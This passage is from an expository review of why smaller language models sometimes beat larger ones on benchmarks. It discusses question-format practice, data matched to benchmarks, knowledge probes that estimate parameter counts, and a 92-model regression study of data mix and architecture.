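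The gap on MMLU seems to come from the lettered format. ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag normally use the cloze format, in which newer models had no significant lead. Rewriting the same questions in the lettered format gave newer models a lead of 12.0 points on ARC and 11.4 on HellaSwag. Scoring MMLU by the full text of the answers cut their lead to 0.8 points. Memorized questions would not produce this pattern, because the ARC and HellaSwag questions were the same in both formats. The synthetic question-and-answer text in Nemotron-CC-HQ gave the small open-sci-ref models a similar advantage.

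The two best-known reversals fit this explanation only loosely. Mistral 7B isn't among the 56 models, which all have published token counts. Its 4.5-point lead over Llama 2 13B on MMLU is smaller than the average effect of date, so differences in format practice could account for it. But nobody outside Mistral AI can check what was in the model's training data. LLaMA 13B's lead over GPT-3 is smaller, at three points.

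These results also support the token explanation. After the models received equal training on the task, their scores closely followed training compute, and Llama 3 8B nearly matched Llama 2 70B. The two used similar compute because the smaller model trained on 7.5 times as many tokens. This suggests that some of the differences between families that look like the effect of better data come from more tokens and more practice on questions with lettered answers.

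There are several reasons not to take the near-zero gaps as proof that all families are equally good:

- Equal training is a fair adjustment only if each model has had enough that more would no longer help. The researchers assume this, and the convergence of old and new models is their main evidence for it.
- Hundreds of thousands of solved mathematics problems teach mathematics as well as format, so the extra training may have closed a real gap in ability on GSM8K.
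- Some gaps on harder tests survived. The newer models' lead on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options, only fell from 3.6 points to 2.4. Their lead on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark fell from 1.6 to 1.3.

The MMLU-Pro result may reflect question format, because the extra training mostly used four-option questions. When the researchers cut MMLU-Pro to four options, the gap after training was 1.6 points and no longer significant. The sample also ends in mid-2024, so it can't show whether newer corpora give a larger advantage.

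### Text on the same subjects

A corpus can also suit a test because it uses similar words. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, measured this with unigram cross-entropy, which compares how often each word appears in a test and in a corpus:

UCE(Q, P) = −Σ Q(w) · log₂ P(w)

Q(w) is the fraction of words in the test that are w, and P(w) is the same fraction in the corpus. The sum runs over every distinct word in the test, and a lower value means a closer match. If "skillet" makes up 1% of a test's words, a corpus that contains it half as often as another corpus scores 0.01 bits worse on that word. The measure ignores word order, so it can't show whether a corpus states any fact correctly.

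Kim and colleagues trained models with 0.4, 1.33 and 3.36 billion parameters on random samples of DCLM, FineWeb-Edu and C4, and the smallest size also on OpenWebText, an older web corpus. Across ten tests, corpora whose vocabulary more closely matched a test's generally produced higher scores on it, even where this contradicted the corpora's reputations. At the largest size, the older C4 beat both newer corpora on HellaSwag and PIQA, the two tests whose vocabulary it matched best. FineWeb-Edu produced the best scores on four tests of school science.

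Corpora differ in more than vocabulary, so the researchers also varied the match within a single corpus. They ranked DCLM documents by how much each brought the corpus's vocabulary closer to that of seven commonsense and science tests, and kept the best 20%. They then trained 1.34-billion-parameter models on 70 billion tokens of either the selected documents or a random sample. The models trained on selected documents averaged about four points higher on the seven tests. Scores on four other tests, including CommonsenseQA and LAMBADA, did not rise consistently as the selection got stricter.

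Copied questions explain little of this gain. After the researchers removed documents that overlapped with the tests and retrained, 3.40 of the 4.13 points remained in a matched pair of runs. In samples of up to a million documents from each corpus, they found overlap with fewer than 0.3% of the questions on nine of 12 tests. For MMLU, the overlap in DCLM was 0.64%. *Infini-gram mini* reports 27.7%, but its search covered the whole corpus and used a different matching rule.

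Word match is clearly limited as an explanation of rank, since it didn't put corpora in the right order on tests of grammar, arithmetic or languages other than English. *Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks Through Perplexity in the Wild* studied finished models instead of corpora. Across 32 models and 89 benchmarks, it found that how well a model predicts certain words in ordinary text also predicts its benchmark scores. The paper presents this as a sign of what the model read in training, though a generally stronger model would also predict such words better.

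### Corpora chosen by their benchmark results

Developers rarely match a corpus to a test deliberately, but they often do it indirectly. Li and colleagues, for example, tried several sets of positive examples for the DCLM filter and kept the one whose models scored best. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a study with authors at Apple, explicitly matched data to benchmarks to study the effect, using a method called benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR).

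BETR starts with 10 million web documents and the practice questions that come with each benchmark, leaving out the test questions. A separate network turns every document and question into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. BETR then ranks all the documents by their similarity to each question and scores each document by its best rank. With more than 14,000 questions, a document had to be in the top 0.002% for at least one of them to reach the top tenth overall. The developer then trains a fastText classifier to predict which documents are in that top tenth, runs it on the whole corpus, and keeps the best 10% of the tokens.

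Most of the selected documents are not copies of the test questions, since even the top-ranked ones are only moderately similar to them. Removing test questions from the corpus changed the average score by only 0.2 points.

The researchers trained over 500 models on different selections of text and fitted a scaling law for each selection. BETR targeted ten standard tests, including HellaSwag, PIQA, WinoGrande, ARC and MMLU. To reach the same average on those tests, models trained on BETR's selection needed 1.8 times less compute than models trained on text from DCLM's filter. On the Nemotron-CC corpus, they needed 2.5 times less compute than models trained with the same filter and 2.8 times less than models trained on Nvidia's own selection. On both corpora, they needed 4.7 times less compute than models trained on unfiltered text.

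Choosing training data to match one test at a time produced very different models from the same pool of text. The table gives scores for models with 7 billion parameters trained on 140 billion tokens.

| Test that BETR aimed at | HellaSwag | PIQA | WinoGrande | ARC-Challenge | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 61.5 | 82.0 | 69.0 | 40.3 | 28.7 |
| WinoGrande | 59.8 | 81.1 | 72.2 | 37.0 | 27.7 |
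| MMLU | 50.8 | 74.1 | 69.7 | 47.2 | 53.0 |
| All ten tests | 59.9 | 81.3 | 71.0 | 49.7 | 48.9 |

The model aimed at HellaSwag beats the one aimed at MMLU by almost 11 points on HellaSwag and trails it by 24 on MMLU. They have the same parameter count, token count and recipe, so which one ranks higher depends on the test. The HellaSwag model is close to chance on MMLU, so the seven-point gap on ARC-Challenge is the safer comparison.

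Whether matching training data to tests helps on unseen tests depends on how many tests the developer targets. Among models with 7 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the one matched to the ten standard tests averaged 66.5 on them, compared with 64.8 for DCLM's filter and 63.3 for unfiltered text. On 39 other tests, the same model averaged 44.2, below the 46.3 for DCLM's filter. Another model, which BETR matched to those 39 tests, averaged 46.4 on them and 65.0 on the standard ten. Targeting many varied tests therefore improved scores on unseen ones, but only to about the level of DCLM's filter.

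The benefit also varied widely between tests. Compared with unfiltered Nemotron-CC text, BETR reduced compute by a factor of 10.4 on ARC-Easy and 9.5 on PIQA, but only 1.8 on WinoGrande. The researchers suggest that selection helps most when the useful information is concentrated in particular documents. A small model with well-chosen data should therefore overtake larger ones more easily on PIQA than on WinoGrande. The researchers studied only English and did not test whether the gains survive post-training.

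### What the commonsense tests reward

Some commonsense tests reward skills other than the one they are meant to measure. Hoffmann, Li and colleagues (2021) showed this in *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models* by scoring each answer option without giving the model the question. The model could only compare how plausible the options were by themselves, so it should score at chance on a test that requires understanding the question. They ran this answer-only baseline on DeepMind's Gopher family, six models with 44 million to 280 billion parameters trained on the same dataset.

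| Test | Chance | What the model sees | 44M | 1.4B | 7.1B | 280B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 25 | answers only | 25.8 | 43.2 | 50.4 | 57.0 |
| HellaSwag | 25 | question and answers | 28.0 | 56.7 | 69.5 | 79.1 |
| PIQA | 50 | answers only | 60.2 | 68.4 | 70.0 | 73.2 |
| PIQA | 50 | question and answers | 62.6 | 74.4 | 77.4 | 80.5 |
| WinoGrande | 50 | answers only | 48.5 | 49.7 | 52.4 | 50.8 |
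| WinoGrande | 50 | question and answers | 51.3 | 58.1 | 64.6 | 71.1 |
| Social IQa | 33 | answers only | 35.5 | 35.8 | 36.9 | 36.3 |
| Social IQa | 33 | question and answers | 42.0 | 46.9 | 48.1 | 50.2 |

When models see only the answers, their scores on WinoGrande and on Social IQa, which asks about people's motives and feelings, stay near chance at every size. Their scores on HellaSwag and PIQA rise steadily with size. Between the smallest and largest models, PIQA scores rose by 17.9 points with the question and by 13.0 without it, so most of the apparent gain in physical common sense was available from the answers alone.

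This makes sense for HellaSwag, because a language model wrote the wrong endings, and a larger model may be better at noticing machine-written text. On either test, training on a lot of similar writing could give a small model the same advantage. But the answer-only score may still partly reflect common sense, because some methods are absurd whatever their goal, and a model needs some knowledge of the world to recognize them. The safest measure is the difference between the two scores, which grew from 2 points to 22 on HellaSwag and from 2 to 7 on PIQA.

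The study wrongly estimated that models would need at least 100 trillion parameters to reach human performance on three of the four tests. The four base models in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* score 94% to 97% on HellaSwag and 93% to 96% on PIQA, close to the human scores. The check found no leaked questions from either test.

If flaws in the tests caused the reversals, fixing the tests should change the rankings. Gevers and Daelemans also ran their 23 models on revised versions of four commonsense tests. GoldenSwag and a filtered Social IQa remove faulty questions, and the other two reword WinoGrande and PIQA. Three of the four revised tests ranked the models in nearly the same order as the originals. The exception, the reworded WinoGrande, called WinoWhat, was a worse guide to performance on a test about people's false beliefs. Its scores had a rank correlation of only 0.35 with scores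 on that test, compared with 0.88 for WinoGrande.

The study's eight other tasks include recognizing sarcasm, interpreting indirect requests and following physical events. Gevers and Daelemans compared the top three models on each commonsense test with the top three on each of these tasks, dividing the number of models on both lists by the number on at least one. One shared model gives 1/5, or 0.2, and two give 0.5. The average never exceeded 0.25, so the lists typically shared about one of their three models, which fits the average shift of six places between the two kinds of test.

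Commonsense scores did help predict two of the tasks, the false-belief test and TRIP, which asks whether a sequence of physical events is possible. The researchers fitted a prediction to five model families and tested it on the sixth. On false beliefs, predictions from size and three general tests were worse than guessing the average, with an R² of about −0.28. Adding the commonsense scores raised R² to 0.48. On TRIP, they raised it from about 0.04 to 0.45.

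This is some evidence that commonsense tests measure a skill that carries across families, but that the skill applies to only a few tasks. Some of the reshuffling is probably noise, because each of the eight tasks has only 31 to about 200 questions. On a 60-question task, a model's score has a standard error of about six points, which is enough to move the model several places in a ranking of 23.

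### When preparation also teaches the skill

Matching training data to a test can also teach the subject the test covers. In the BETR experiments, the model trained on data chosen to match ARC-Easy scored 48.1 on MMLU, compared with 53.0 for the model matched to MMLU itself and 27.7 for the one matched to WinoGrande. Text chosen for school science questions evidently taught material that MMLU also covers. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare task training to altitude training before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. Altitude training gave runners an advantage there, but the organizers didn't ban it, and it became an accepted way to prepare.

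A score can therefore result from preparation and still reflect a real ability. It matters how far that ability extends, which a single benchmark can't show. Suppose a 7-billion-parameter model beats a 13-billion-parameter one from another family on HellaSwag. An evaluator could give both models the same practice with the question format, then test them on newly written questions of the same kind, and finally on different tasks that need the same everyday knowledge and that neither developer used to choose training data.

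If the smaller model's lead disappears after equal practice, it came mostly from familiarity with the format, provided the practice material didn't also teach the subject. If the lead survives equal practice but disappears on the new questions, memorized questions are the likely cause. If it holds on the new questions but not on other tasks, the smaller model has a real but narrow skill. Only a lead that also holds on the other tasks would show that the smaller model is better at commonsense reasoning in general.

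The BETR results come closest to this last comparison, although they involve models of equal size. When BETR selected training data to match the ten standard tests, the resulting model scored 1.7 points higher on those tests than a model trained on data from DCLM's filter, but 2.1 points lower on 39 others. The model had not seen the test questions, so the gain was real, but it didn't extend to the other tests. DCLM's lead over unfiltered text is harder to dismiss, because the model trained on its filtered data did about as well on the 39 other tests as a model whose data BETR had selected to match them.

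## The case that size still limits what a model knows

Good data and practice with the question format can lift a small model above a larger one on tests of commonsense, science and arithmetic. They help much less with a question such as when a particular college in Taiwan opened. Nobody can work out the year by reasoning, so a model must have stored it in its parameters. If storage space is the limit, size should predict rank even across model families on tests that ask only for such facts.

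*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) makes this argument and tests it on open-weight models. Bojie Li, chief scientist of the startup Pine AI, is not the Li who led the DCLM project. The paper appeared in April 2026, and a mid-year revision changed the scoring and many of the numbers.

### The cost of a fact in bits

A bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer. Li's example is the year an institution was founded. If that could be any of about 500 years, from roughly 1500 to 2025, identifying the right one takes log2(500), or about 9 bits. Background knowledge reduces this only a little. Someone who could rule out every year before 1850 would still need about 7.5 bits. Better architecture or training cannot bring the number of bits close to zero, because nothing else in the model predicts the exact year.

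Li draws on earlier studies that put a network's storage capacity at 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter, so one founding year takes between two and five parameters. A 7-billion-parameter model could hold at most 14 to 25 billion bits, and it needs much of that space for vocabulary, grammar and skills. By another estimate in the paper, memorizing every fact in Wikidata, Wikipedia's sister database, would take about a trillion parameters, even if the model saw each fact 100 times.

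A procedure takes much less space to store than the answers it produces. A table of the sums of all pairs of three-digit numbers has 810,000 entries, while the rule for long addition fits in a few lines. A network that learns the rule doesn't need the table, and a better training recipe can help a small network find a rule that older networks of its size missed. Li therefore divides a model's parameters into three shares, for facts, procedures and language. Better training can shrink the shares for procedures and language, but the number of facts sets a minimum for the share that holds them.

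Web text mentions a few things constantly and most things rarely. A model learns the often-mentioned facts first, so extra parameters go to increasingly obscure ones. On a test with questions spread evenly from famous to obscure facts, each tenfold increase in size should therefore add about the same number of points.

### Seven tiers of obscurity

The test has 1,400 questions in seven difficulty tiers of 200 each. An easy question asks for the capital of Portugal, and a harder one asks for the year National Pingtung University of Education opened. Many of the hardest questions name a computer scientist and ask for their research field, plus one paper, system, institution or co-author as evidence.

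Li sorted the questions into seven tiers using six landmark models, from Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters up to Kimi K2.5 with a trillion and Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Pro. The fourth tier, for example, holds the questions that the fourth landmark answers and the third does not. The seventh holds the questions that no landmark answered. A model's score is the average of its seven tier scores.

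In the revised paper, a line fitted to 93 open-weight models from 19 developers gives

accuracy = 0.24 + 0.159 · log10(N)

where N is the total parameter count in billions. The models run from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, and R² is 0.910. The line predicts 38% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 54% for one with 70 billion.

Li ran 30 models with and without a reasoning mode, and turning it on raised accuracy by only 2.3 points on average. One would expect a small gain if the answers can't be worked out by reasoning.

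Li then checked how well size predicts scores on ordinary benchmarks. In the table, SimpleQA is a set of short factual questions, and the last column is the gain at a fixed parameter count.

| Test | Models | R² of size with test score | R² of size with probe score, same models | Gain per month at fixed size, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 10 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| MMLU | 30 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.58 |
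| MMLU-Pro | 25 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| GPQA | 30 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 1.99 |

The more a test depends on reasoning, the less size predicts the score and the faster models of a given size have improved. Part of the contrast between the benchmarks and Li's probes comes from the setups, because developers reported the benchmark scores themselves, while Li ran all the probes the same way. The time trend is harder to explain by setup. Over 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, probe accuracy at a fixed size rose by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Developers multiplied their token budgets and improved their filters over that period, yet models of a given size still recalled about as many obscure facts as before.

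An R² of 0.91 overstates how well size predicts rank, because the models span four orders of magnitude and any real effect of size will look strong over such a range. The 90% prediction band extends a factor of 3.2 in size either way, or about 8 points of accuracy. If the errors are roughly normal, a model twice the size of its rival will outscore it about three times in four, and a model ten times the size almost always will. Large reversals still occur. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and 3.3 scored like models about four times their size, while Llama 4 Scout, with 109 billion parameters, scored like one with 18 billion. Li suspects that Scout's training made it refuse too often.

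The design also favors the theory. Li used landmark models of increasing size to define the tiers, and dropped about 15% of the candidate questions because a smaller landmark answered them correctly and a larger one didn't. Both steps push the results toward a straight line, as does leaving out models that refused extremely often or that post-training had damaged. A fit to 100 open models in the same paper has an R² of only 0.815. SimpleQA is the best check on this because its questions weren't chosen by model size. Its R² of 0.90 supports the theory, though that fit uses only ten models.

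### What the reanalysis changed

The April version became known for its estimates of the sizes of closed models. If accuracy depends on size, one can use the same equation to estimate a model's size from its score. Li estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 has 5.3 trillion.

Benjamin and Lawrence reran the analysis with Li's released code and found that, contrary to the paper, it raised every negative tier score to zero. That version of the analysis took off a point for every wrong answer, so a model that guessed badly on a hard tier could get a negative score there. The floor mostly helped small models, which guess more. Without it, scores for models below 1 billion parameters fell from about 0.05 to −0.39, while scores for those above 500 billion fell only from 0.57 to 0.51.

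The floor changed the estimates a lot because it flattened the line. A tenfold increase in size adds about 15 points with the floor and about 28 without it. A closed model that scores 10 points above a typical trillion-parameter model would have 4.8 trillion parameters on the flatter line and 2.3 trillion on the steeper one. Removing the floor also lowered R² from 0.917 to 0.815. Benjamin and Lawrence got R² values between 0.78 and 0.92 across all their checks.

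Benjamin and Lawrence also found that every question in the three hardest tiers comes from one of two narrow sources, Wikidata entries and records of computer scientists. They flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions as ambiguous or wrong, including a quarter of those about researchers. One question is which country Cape Simpson is in. The expected answer is Greenland, but Alaska and Antarctica also have capes of that name. Another question lists a well-known database researcher under programming languages, so a model that answers "databases" gets no credit.

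After removing both the floor and the flagged questions, they estimated GPT-5.5 at about 1.5 trillion parameters. They offer this as a sign that the method is too sensitive to such choices, not as the true figure. Li's revision does not penalize wrong answers, which makes the floor irrelevant, and it leaves out 89 ambiguous questions. It estimates GPT-5.5 at 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

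Three estimates of one model's size fall between 1.5 and 9.7 trillion parameters, a range too wide to be of much use. The relation between size and accuracy among open models is much better supported. Even when Benjamin and Lawrence gave each developer or model family its own baseline, they found that accuracy rises with the logarithm of size and that models of a fixed size have not improved over time.

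### Total and active parameters

The storage argument implies that a mixture-of-experts model's factual knowledge should depend on its total parameter count, not its active count. Different tokens go to different experts, so training can store a fact in any of them.

Across 41 mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predict Li's probe scores better than active parameters do, with an R² of 0.67 against 0.41. Benjamin and Lawrence point out that this gap exaggerates the difference, because most of these models have between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, and any predictor looks weak over so narrow a range. When they used the first version's results to compare the typical error in predicting a model's size, the error was only about 13% larger with active parameters than with total parameters.

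A comparison with dense models is more convincing. Benjamin and Lawrence report that a mixture-of-experts model with 600 billion total parameters and 37 billion active ones stores about as much knowledge as a dense model with 600 billion. On Li's line, dense models of those two sizes would be 19 points apart, a gap large enough to see despite the scatter. By the same reasoning, EngGPT2, with 16 billion total and 3 billion active parameters, should do as well on factual questions as a dense 16-billion-parameter model.

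### Quebec French idioms

Spare capacity doesn't help a model answer questions about facts missing from its training corpus. *Idiom Understanding as a Tool to Measure the Dialect Gap* (Beauchemin, Tremblay and colleagues, 2025) tested 111 models on 4,633 expressions from Quebec, each with ten possible definitions. One expression, literally "fasten your woolly hat with wire", means "brace yourself", which a speaker of standard French couldn't infer from the words. Seven models with 32 billion parameters scored between 3.95% and 53.87%. The line from Li's probes would predict a gap that wide between models that differ more than a thousandfold in size.

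The lowest score in that range, 3.95% from the instruction-tuned OLMo 2, probably reflects a systematic error rather than missing knowledge, since guessing would give 10%. The model scored only 1.70% on a matching test of expressions from standard French. The prompt asked for the position of the right definition counted from zero, so a model that counted from one would miss even the questions it knew.

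Chocolatine 2, a French-tuned model with 14 billion parameters, scored 72.1% on the standard French expressions and 11.3% on the Quebec ones. Its size and the answer format were the same in both tests, so the gap most likely arose because it had read very little Quebec French. Beauchemin and colleagues note that its developer tuned it on English text machine-translated into standard French.

They call the correlation between size and score weak, though nearly all the open models they tested had fewer than 50 billion parameters. In their full results, the highest score by an open model below that size was 57.4%, from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model. Open models above 100 billion scored between 64% and 86%, except Cohere's 104-billion-parameter Command R+, which scored 44.6%. So size mattered here too, but a difference in exposure was enough for a model one-seventh the size to score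 higher. A language model also wrote the wrong definitions, so, as on HellaSwag, a model could spot them more easily without knowing the idiom.

Capacity and exposure can both limit what a model knows if it learns facts roughly in order of how often they appear in its training corpus, with its size determining how far down that list it gets. Li's results support this. On 78 questions about places and institutions, English Wikipedia page views correlated at 0.77 with the share of models that knew the answer. Each fact also needs its own mentions in the corpus. For the most prominent places and institutions, models got the name right 73% of the time on average and the founding year only 47%, presumably because most texts that mention a famous bridge don't give the year it opened.

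### MiniCPM5 and the penalty for wrong answers

Even if size limits how much a model can store, a small model can do well on the general index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026), because the index combines tests of reasoning, coding and practical tasks. In December, MiniCPM5-15B, from the Chinese lab OpenBMB, scored 11 on it with 15 billion total parameters and 2.8 billion active ones. Meta's Muse Glimmer, with 30 billion parameters, scored 6, and K2 Horizon, with 36 billion, scored 14.

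Scores on the knowledge index, AA-Omniscience, are a more direct challenge to the claim that size limits what a model knows. MiniCPM5-15B scored −2, ahead of a Qwen3.8 model with 27 billion parameters (−6) and K2 Horizon (−11).

The index doesn't measure how many facts a model knows, however. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 questions on 42 topics, which models must answer without search or other tools. The instructions tell the model that declining is better than answering wrongly. The score is

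index = 100 · (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

where c is the number of correct answers, p the partly correct ones, i the incorrect ones and a the questions that the model declined. Plain accuracy is c divided by the same total. A model that declines everything gets an index of 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models in the original study.

The index is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so subtracting the index from the accuracy gives the percentage of wrong answers. Artificial Analysis (2026) published both numbers in February for two versions of MiniMax M2, a Chinese open-weight model, and in September for a smaller MiniCPM5 and a Qwen3.5 model.

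| Model | Correct | Wrong | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM5-2B | 8% | 20% | −12 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 16% | 69% | −53 |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 22% | 52% | −30 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 25% | 66% | −41 |

Qwen3.5 9B answered twice as many questions correctly as MiniCPM5-2B but scored 41 points lower, because MiniCPM5-2B attempted only 29% of the questions. MiniMax M2.5 answered slightly more questions correctly than its predecessor but scored lower because it guessed more often.

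An index of −2 could therefore mean 10% correct and 12% wrong, or 30% correct and 32% wrong. MiniCPM5-15B may well have learned fewer facts than Qwen3.8 27B but be better at declining questions it would get wrong. Even if MiniCPM5-15B had learned more facts, that would be unremarkable, since a model 1.8 times larger would score higher on Li's probes only about 70% of the time.

The larger open models lead on plain accuracy. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that two very large models, Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek R1, had the highest accuracy among open models. On its index, Llama 3.1 405B beat larger versions of Kimi K2 because it was less likely to give a wrong answer when it couldn't give the right one.

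Plain accuracy has the opposite bias because it gives a refusal no more credit than a wrong answer. Li's estimates for Claude Opus fall from about 1.3 trillion parameters for version 4.6 to 236 billion for version 4.8. Li doesn't believe the model shrank, and points out that the later versions refuse far more often. Comparing what two models have stored requires either knowing how many questions each one attempted as well as how many it got right, or making both answer every question.

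## How much separates families once parameters and tokens are counted

Size predicts scores well even across families on questions that ask for stored facts, but much less well on most other tests. The proposed explanations differ on how large a gap between families should remain after accounting for both size and training tokens. If token budgets explain why some smaller models outscore larger ones, two models with the same parameter and token counts should score nearly the same, whoever built them. A clear gap should remain if filtering or preparation for the tests matters more. Regressions with a baseline for each family can't settle this, because the baseline includes the effect of the token budget.

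### Predicting the scores of 92 base models

Liu and colleagues presented the most direct attempt at an answer in November 2025 at EMNLP, a conference on language processing. They studied 92 base models that date from 2019 to 2024 and have between 11 million and 110 billion parameters. They included only models whose parameter and token counts were public.

The features recorded for each model fall into three groups. The first describes the architecture, such as the network width, the number of attention heads and the method for marking word order. The second describes the training data: the token budget, the share of English, and the percentages of web text, code, books, reference works and academic text. The third comes from text that the trained model writes without a prompt.

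They used boosted decision trees to predict scores from these features. A decision tree sorts models by yes-or-no questions, such as whether a model has more than 6 billion parameters or more than 20% code in its corpus, and assigns a predicted score to each final group. Boosting adds small trees one at a time, each fitted to the errors that remain. The method doesn't need a preset formula relating features to scores, so it can handle thresholds and non-numeric features, but it can't extrapolate beyond the sizes and token budgets in the database.

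The researchers split the models into three parts, fitted the trees on two, and predicted the scores in the third, repeating this so that each part was predicted once. They started with only parameters and tokens as features, then kept adding whichever feature cut the error most until no remaining feature reduced it. The table gives the average error in percentage points on eight of the tests. HumanEval is the set of programming problems, and LAMBADA asks for the last word of a story.

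| Test | Median guess | Parameters and tokens, log-linear fit | Parameters and tokens, trees | All features, trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 12.26 | 4.29 | 3.93 | 3.18 |
| WinoGrande | 10.14 | 3.99 | 3.39 | 3.09 |
| ARC-Challenge | 13.23 | 4.91 | 4.36 | 3.67 |
| GSM8K | 15.65 | 11.03 | 6.04 | 5.10 |
| MMLU, 5-shot | 12.25 | 8.39 | 3.97 | 3.54 |
| HumanEval | 11.79 | 8.61 | 8.08 | 6.93 |
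| LAMBADA | 16.89 | 9.60 | 9.51 | 6.85 |
| TruthfulQA | 3.72 | 3.40 | 2.75 | 2.29 |

The median guess predicts the same middling score for every model. On HellaSwag, WinoGrande and ARC-Challenge, parameter and token counts remove about two thirds of its error. The other features remove another 3% to 6% of the original error, and between a quarter and a third remains. The other features reduce the error left by parameters and tokens most on LAMBADA (28%) and least, among these eight benchmarks, on WinoGrande (9%).

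Both middle columns combine parameters and tokens, so the table doesn't show how well parameters alone predict scores. The commonsense study of 23 models is a better guide to that. There, size alone accounted for only about 32% of the variation in scores.

An error of three or four points is large enough to change the order of models in a ranking. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, an average error of 3.93 points means that the difference between two models' errors has a standard deviation of about 7 points. If the trees predicted that one model would beat another by 5 points on HellaSwag, the order would be wrong about 24% of the time when they used parameters and tokens, and about 19% of the time when they used all the features.

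### Why the table may understate the gap between families

The trees do much better than the log-linear fit on GSM8K and MMLU, though both use the same two inputs. Part of the reason is surely that many small models score near zero or near chance, where a straight line fits poorly. But the token count can also identify a model's family. The database contains 17 Pythia models from EleutherAI, all trained on about 300 billion tokens. A tree that isolates that token count can learn that Pythia models score poorly for their size, which may be due as much to their corpus and age as to the number of tokens.

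The researchers' random split of the models adds to this. Eight of the Pythia sizes appear twice, once trained on the original corpus and once on a deduplicated one. A random split will often put one version in the fitting set and the other in the test set, where it is easy to predict. Holding out whole families would be a harder test, probably with larger errors, and would better show how well the fit predicts models from a new developer.

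Choosing the extra features had the opposite effect. Liu and colleagues selected them from a long list using the same 92 models on which they reported the final errors, so some of the chosen features may fit chance patterns in that sample. The published p-values, some as small as 10^-22, don't rule this out. They come from repeating the procedure with 50 random seeds, so they show that the gain is stable across different splits of these models, not that it would appear in a different set of models.

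### Code in the data mix

Of the data features, code share is the one the trees use most widely. The researchers computed Shapley values to see how each feature moved the predictions. A feature's Shapley value for a model is the change in the predicted score when that feature is revealed, averaged over every possible order of revealing the features.

As code's share of the training data grows beyond roughly 20% to 25%, the predicted HumanEval score rises and the predicted scores on HellaSwag, WinoGrande, ARC-Challenge and LAMBADA fall. Liu and colleagues conclude that 15% to 25% is a reasonable balance, and that about 8% is best for a developer who cares only about language tasks. A 13-billion-parameter model with 40% code might therefore lose on HellaSwag to a 7-billion-parameter model with 10% code, but beat it easily on HumanEval.

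The models trained on a lot of code, though, differ from general-purpose models in more than their share of code. They include most of Salesforce's 11 CodeGen models and PolyCoder, all built for programming. The researchers also trained five 220-million-parameter models of their own, with 0%, 20%, 60%, 80% and 100% code, but five models that small are weak evidence for a rule about large ones.

They therefore ran a separate check, training 460-million-parameter models on four mixes of text and code from Dolma, an open corpus, and measuring the loss on the correct answers (lower is better).

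| Code share | HumanEval | LAMBADA | WinoGrande | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.533 | 3.406 | 3.944 | 2.300 |
| 20% | 1.350 | 3.419 | 3.989 | 2.293 |
| 25% | 1.331 | 3.426 | 3.966 | 2.295 |
| 30% | 1.331 | 3.426 | 3.967 | 2.295 |

Doubling the code share from 10% to 20% cut the coding loss by 12%, but adding more code brought almost no further gain. The language losses got worse, as the meta-analysis predicted, but by about 1% or less, and WinoGrande was worst at 20% rather than 30%. The last two rows have identical losses to three decimals on three tests, which would rarely happen with two different mixes, so one of the rows may contain a copying error. The table leaves out ARC because its published loss at 30% code is also identical to the WinoGrande loss beside it.

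The check was also limited because each model stopped after 10 billion tokens, a tenth of its planned training schedule. No run used 8% code, the supposed optimum for language, or 15%, the lower end of the recommended range. The result supports the claim that a little code helps coding a lot, but it provides less evidence about the language penalty, which is what matters for commonsense tests.

A second check tested web text, which the trees associated with lower scores on TruthfulQA. Accuracy fell from 28.9% with 30% web text to 28.0% with 90%. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, so the difference is about seven answers, well within chance.

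### Reading the data mix from what a model writes

Many developers don't disclose their data mix. Liu and colleagues tried to recover it by sampling from each model without a prompt. A base model learns to assign high probability to text like its training text, so the samples should contain different kinds of text in roughly the same proportions as the training data.

The researchers prompted each model with only the start-of-document token and sampled 5,000 to 10,000 passages. GPT-4o-mini sorted the passages into web text, code, books, reference works and academic text. To check the sorting, one researcher labeled 300 documents from known corpora by hand. After the team dropped the incoherent and unclassifiable documents, the researcher and GPT-4o-mini agreed on 86% of the remaining 258.

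They then tested the method on models trained on three open corpora, where the true mix is known. The correlation between the true share and the share in the model's own writing was 0.916 for web text, 0.83 for reference works, 0.82 for academic text, 0.68 for code and 0.37 for books. The web figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because there were only three true web shares to recover and a method that could merely tell the corpora apart would produce a high correlation. The lower correlation for code is also a problem, since code share is the feature that matters most.

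The free writing gave clues about training data that the documentation often leaves out. Models whose developers used a lot of synthetic text, such as Microsoft's Phi models, wrote more question words, and models that wrote more question words scored better on ARC-Challenge and WinoGrande. Qwen2 72B, given no prompt, wrote a school exercise about the price of cinema tickets for a family, with answers lettered A to D. The frequency of question words may therefore measure how much practice a model had with test-like material. But unlike the code share, it is a property of the finished model and not a choice the developer made, and a more capable model might simply write better questions.

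### What a survey of released models can't show

All of this evidence is observational. Liu and colleagues say their associations need to be tested by experiment before anyone treats them as causal. Developers who chose one good setting tended to choose others, and popular settings changed over time. The features don't include release date, so a feature that became common in 2024 can appear to cause gains that came from other improvements made by then.

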